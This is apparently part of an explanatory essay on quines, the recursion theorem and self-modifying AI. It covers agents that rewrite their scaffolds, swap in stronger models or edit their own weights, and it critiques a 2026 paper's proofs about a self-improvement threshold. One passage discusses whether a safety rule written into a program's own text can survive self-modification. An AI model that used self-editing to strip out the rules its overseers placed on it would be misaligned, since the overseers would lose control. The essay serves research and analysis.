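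### Self-descriptions that go out of date

A quine's description of itself is correct when the programmer writes it, but a later edit can make it wrong. Take the earlier program that stores its body twice, and change its last line from `print(me)` to `print(len(me))`:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(me)'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The program now has 62 characters, but it prints 57. The edit changed the instructions but not the quoted copy, so the variable `me` still holds the text of the old program. Python gives no error or other sign that the program's description of itself is out of date.

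If we make the same change only inside the quotation marks, the program still prints text instead of a number, but that text is a new program with the change in both places. The new program has 67 characters and prints 67. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine works similarly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a change to the description on its tape reappears as a working part in its offspring.

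The `exec` template needs only one edit, because its quoted copy also serves as the instructions. Whatever computation a programmer writes inside the string, the description stays correct. Only the frame around the string can get out of step, as it does when someone adds a command at the end:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print(len(me))'; exec(s); print(0)
```

This program has 67 characters, but it prints 57 before it prints 0.

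An agent that edits itself while running can also mistake its new source code for the code that is running. Python compiles the whole string before `exec` starts to run it, so if the program assigns a new string to `s` partway through, any text it builds from `s` describes a version that isn't running yet. Similarly, if the program reads its own file after the file has changed since Python loaded it, it gets the new text while the computer runs the old version. To describe itself correctly, the agent has to keep track of which version is running or inspect the running code.

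### Agents that edit the code around a model

Some existing AI agents inspect and edit their own code. Such an agent usually consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called the scaffold, which contains its prompts, tools and working procedure. The model is a fairly short program that uses billions of numbers, called weights, set by training.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that reads its scaffold from Python's working memory and replaces parts of it while the program runs, a technique called monkey patching. The main function calls itself after each round, so the new code takes effect in the next one. Python supplies the code, so the agent doesn't need a quine, and it reads the current version rather than a stored copy.

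Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure it uses to edit itself. In 100 trials on a set of mathematics problems, 4% stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged this procedure. Performance fell temporarily in 92% of the trials, and 14% ended with a worse agent than they started with. Having an accurate copy of the code evidently did not enable the model to predict what its changes would do.

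The agent could not alter the weights of its language model, which Yin and colleagues leave to future work, but it could change which model it used. When restricted to GPT-3.5, it solved 64.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 28.0% for a standard step-by-step reasoning method. Without restrictions, it solved 90.6%, mainly because it had started to call stronger models such as GPT-4o.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. An agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and, if the agent runs and can still edit code, adds it to an archive from which the system picks the next agents to modify. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on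 another.

These agents read their code from files, so they don't need a quine either. They too use language models with fixed weights, and they cannot edit the program that maintains the archive and selects from it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making changes.

An agent with fixed weights may still have considerable room to improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that rewriting the scaffold can keep expanding the range of changes an agent can make. The paper suggests testing this hypothesis by varying the scaffold while keeping the model the same.

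### A threshold derived from Kleene's theorem

In their July 2026 paper, which compares a quine with von Neumann's machine, Zhang and colleagues try to explain why such self-improvement soon levels off. Von Neumann believed that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues propose that an AI system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate and evaluate its own operation. They call this ability introspection and try to construct it from the recursion theorem.

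The construction starts with Rogers's version of the theorem, which the paper attributes to Kleene, and applies it to a function f_T that simulates a program for at most T steps:

> φ_e = φ_f_T(e)

If f_T(e) is the text of a program that carries out this simulation, some program e does simulate itself for T steps. But the equation only requires e and f_T(e) to have the same output. Suppose f_T(e) prints "still running" if the simulation doesn't finish. A program that waits for more than T steps and then prints "still running" satisfies the equation without simulating anything. The paper's appendix instead defines f_T(e) as a record of the simulation together with e's text. The equation is then about whatever program has that record as its text, which has nothing to do with self-simulation.

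For self-improvement, the paper adds an evaluator V and a modifier M. Let g(x) = M(V(f_T(x))), the text that results from simulating, evaluating and modifying x. The paper applies the theorem again to get a program ω with

> φ_ω = φ_g(ω)

According to this equation, ω and its modified version behave identically, so the modification achieves nothing. The paper needs a program that outputs its modified version, or φ_ω(x) = g(ω). Kleene's own version of the theorem provides one. The appendix uses this second equation to define a program's successor, but treats the two equations as if they described the same program. If one program satisfied both, its successor g(ω) would behave as ω does and output g(ω), which is its own text. The successor would therefore be a quine, and all later successors would be copies of it.

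The mistake is easy to repair, since the later theorems rely mainly on the second equation. One of them states that a program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications. But under the paper's definitions, each program contains its own modifier, so it has exactly one successor. If the modifier returns every text unchanged, the program never changes. The proof switches to whatever modifier is convenient, so it shows only that for every target, some modifier leads there.

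Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule in a program's own text is never secure, and that something outside the program must enforce it. This may be good advice for systems whose changes nobody can predict, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a modifier that always copies both the rule and itself will preserve the rule.

Under the theorem from the first section, a self-contained program must consist of a body, a description of the body, and an interpreter for that description. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the program supplies its text. A program that receives its text from outside needs no such structure, though the paper classes it as not fully autonomous. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Gödel Agent or the Darwin Gödel Machine. The proof also assumes that a program changes itself by writing out its whole text again, but a program that edits its memory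 can change a single line.

According to the paper, self-reference also doubles the code needed for every new function, because the code has to appear in both the body and the description. The `exec` template, which contains its body only once, is a counterexample.

The remaining theorems are closer to known results. One applies Rice's theorem to show that no program can always decide whether a modification is an improvement. Others show that if V checks proofs and M searches for them, the system matches a Gödel machine and so also needs a sound proof system. The threshold itself is a conjecture, as the paper states, and nobody has a complexity measure that could locate it.

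A review of research on language models, published with the theory, rates the models' knowledge of their own abilities as partial, their prediction of their own behaviour as weak, their detection of their own errors as unreliable, and their self-modification as shallow. Some of the evidence conflicts. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model can after training on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no sign that a model has special access to its own knowledge of language.

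Zhang and colleagues say the review isn't meant to test their theory, and it couldn't, because it includes no system above the proposed threshold for comparison. They mention other reasons improvement might level off, such as poor feedback and training on a model's own output.

A computer stores each of a model's weights as a finite string of bits, which a program can copy exactly. This contradicts the paper's further argument that a model could describe its weights only approximately because they are numbers rather than symbols. Size is a more serious obstacle. At two bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, far more than a language model can read at once, but a program can open the file and examine it in parts.

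### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, several groups let language models do this. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that could read and replace most of them in a Python session. It could not change the first or last parts of the network, and the session blocked the usual training methods. The model also received its graded answers to practice problems and could run itself up to 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions or inspect its internal activity.

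One edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Many of the original model's failures were answers that ran on until they reached the length limit, including one that repeated a single sentence 549 times. Even with access to the weights, the model had to run edited copies to determine what its changes did. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

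Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on each other, although the researchers describe a model that keeps getting better. Two edits were significantly better than the original, and in five sessions the model withdrew its edit.

In another experiment, the researchers filled eight rows of one weight table in a copy of the model with noise, and the undamaged model found and repaired the damage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can diagnose itself when its own weights are faulty.

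*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, could improve itself with little sign of understanding. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 11.8% to 62.2% in the best case. For one of its most successful edits, the model explained that someone had wrongly multiplied certain weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this, but the edit multiplied them by that number. When the list of weight tables followed the order of the network's layers, 62% of the edits were in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order.

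A fixed outer program tested these edits and kept the successful ones, and this selection explains much of the gain. In one comparison on the school problems, random edits with the same selection reached 32.8% and the model's own edits reached 31.9%. On harder problems, the model's edits reached 17.3%, while random edits produced no improvement within the same number of attempts.

These results weaken the review's conclusion that self-modification is limited to code. They don't refute the theorem about self-contained programs, because the researchers supplied the weights and the tools. The conjecture concerns continued improvement over many rounds, for which there is still little evidence. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), each edited model wrote the next edit, and after five rounds average accuracy on new problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%. *Self-Upgrading Embodied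 Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) let an agent for simulated household tasks edit its weights on four successive nights. The agent kept only the second night's edit, which raised the share of completed tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%, and found no later edit worth keeping.

Ling and colleagues tested more directly whether a model becomes better at editing itself. In some runs the edited model proposed the next edit, and in others the original model proposed every edit. On average the two methods did about equally well.
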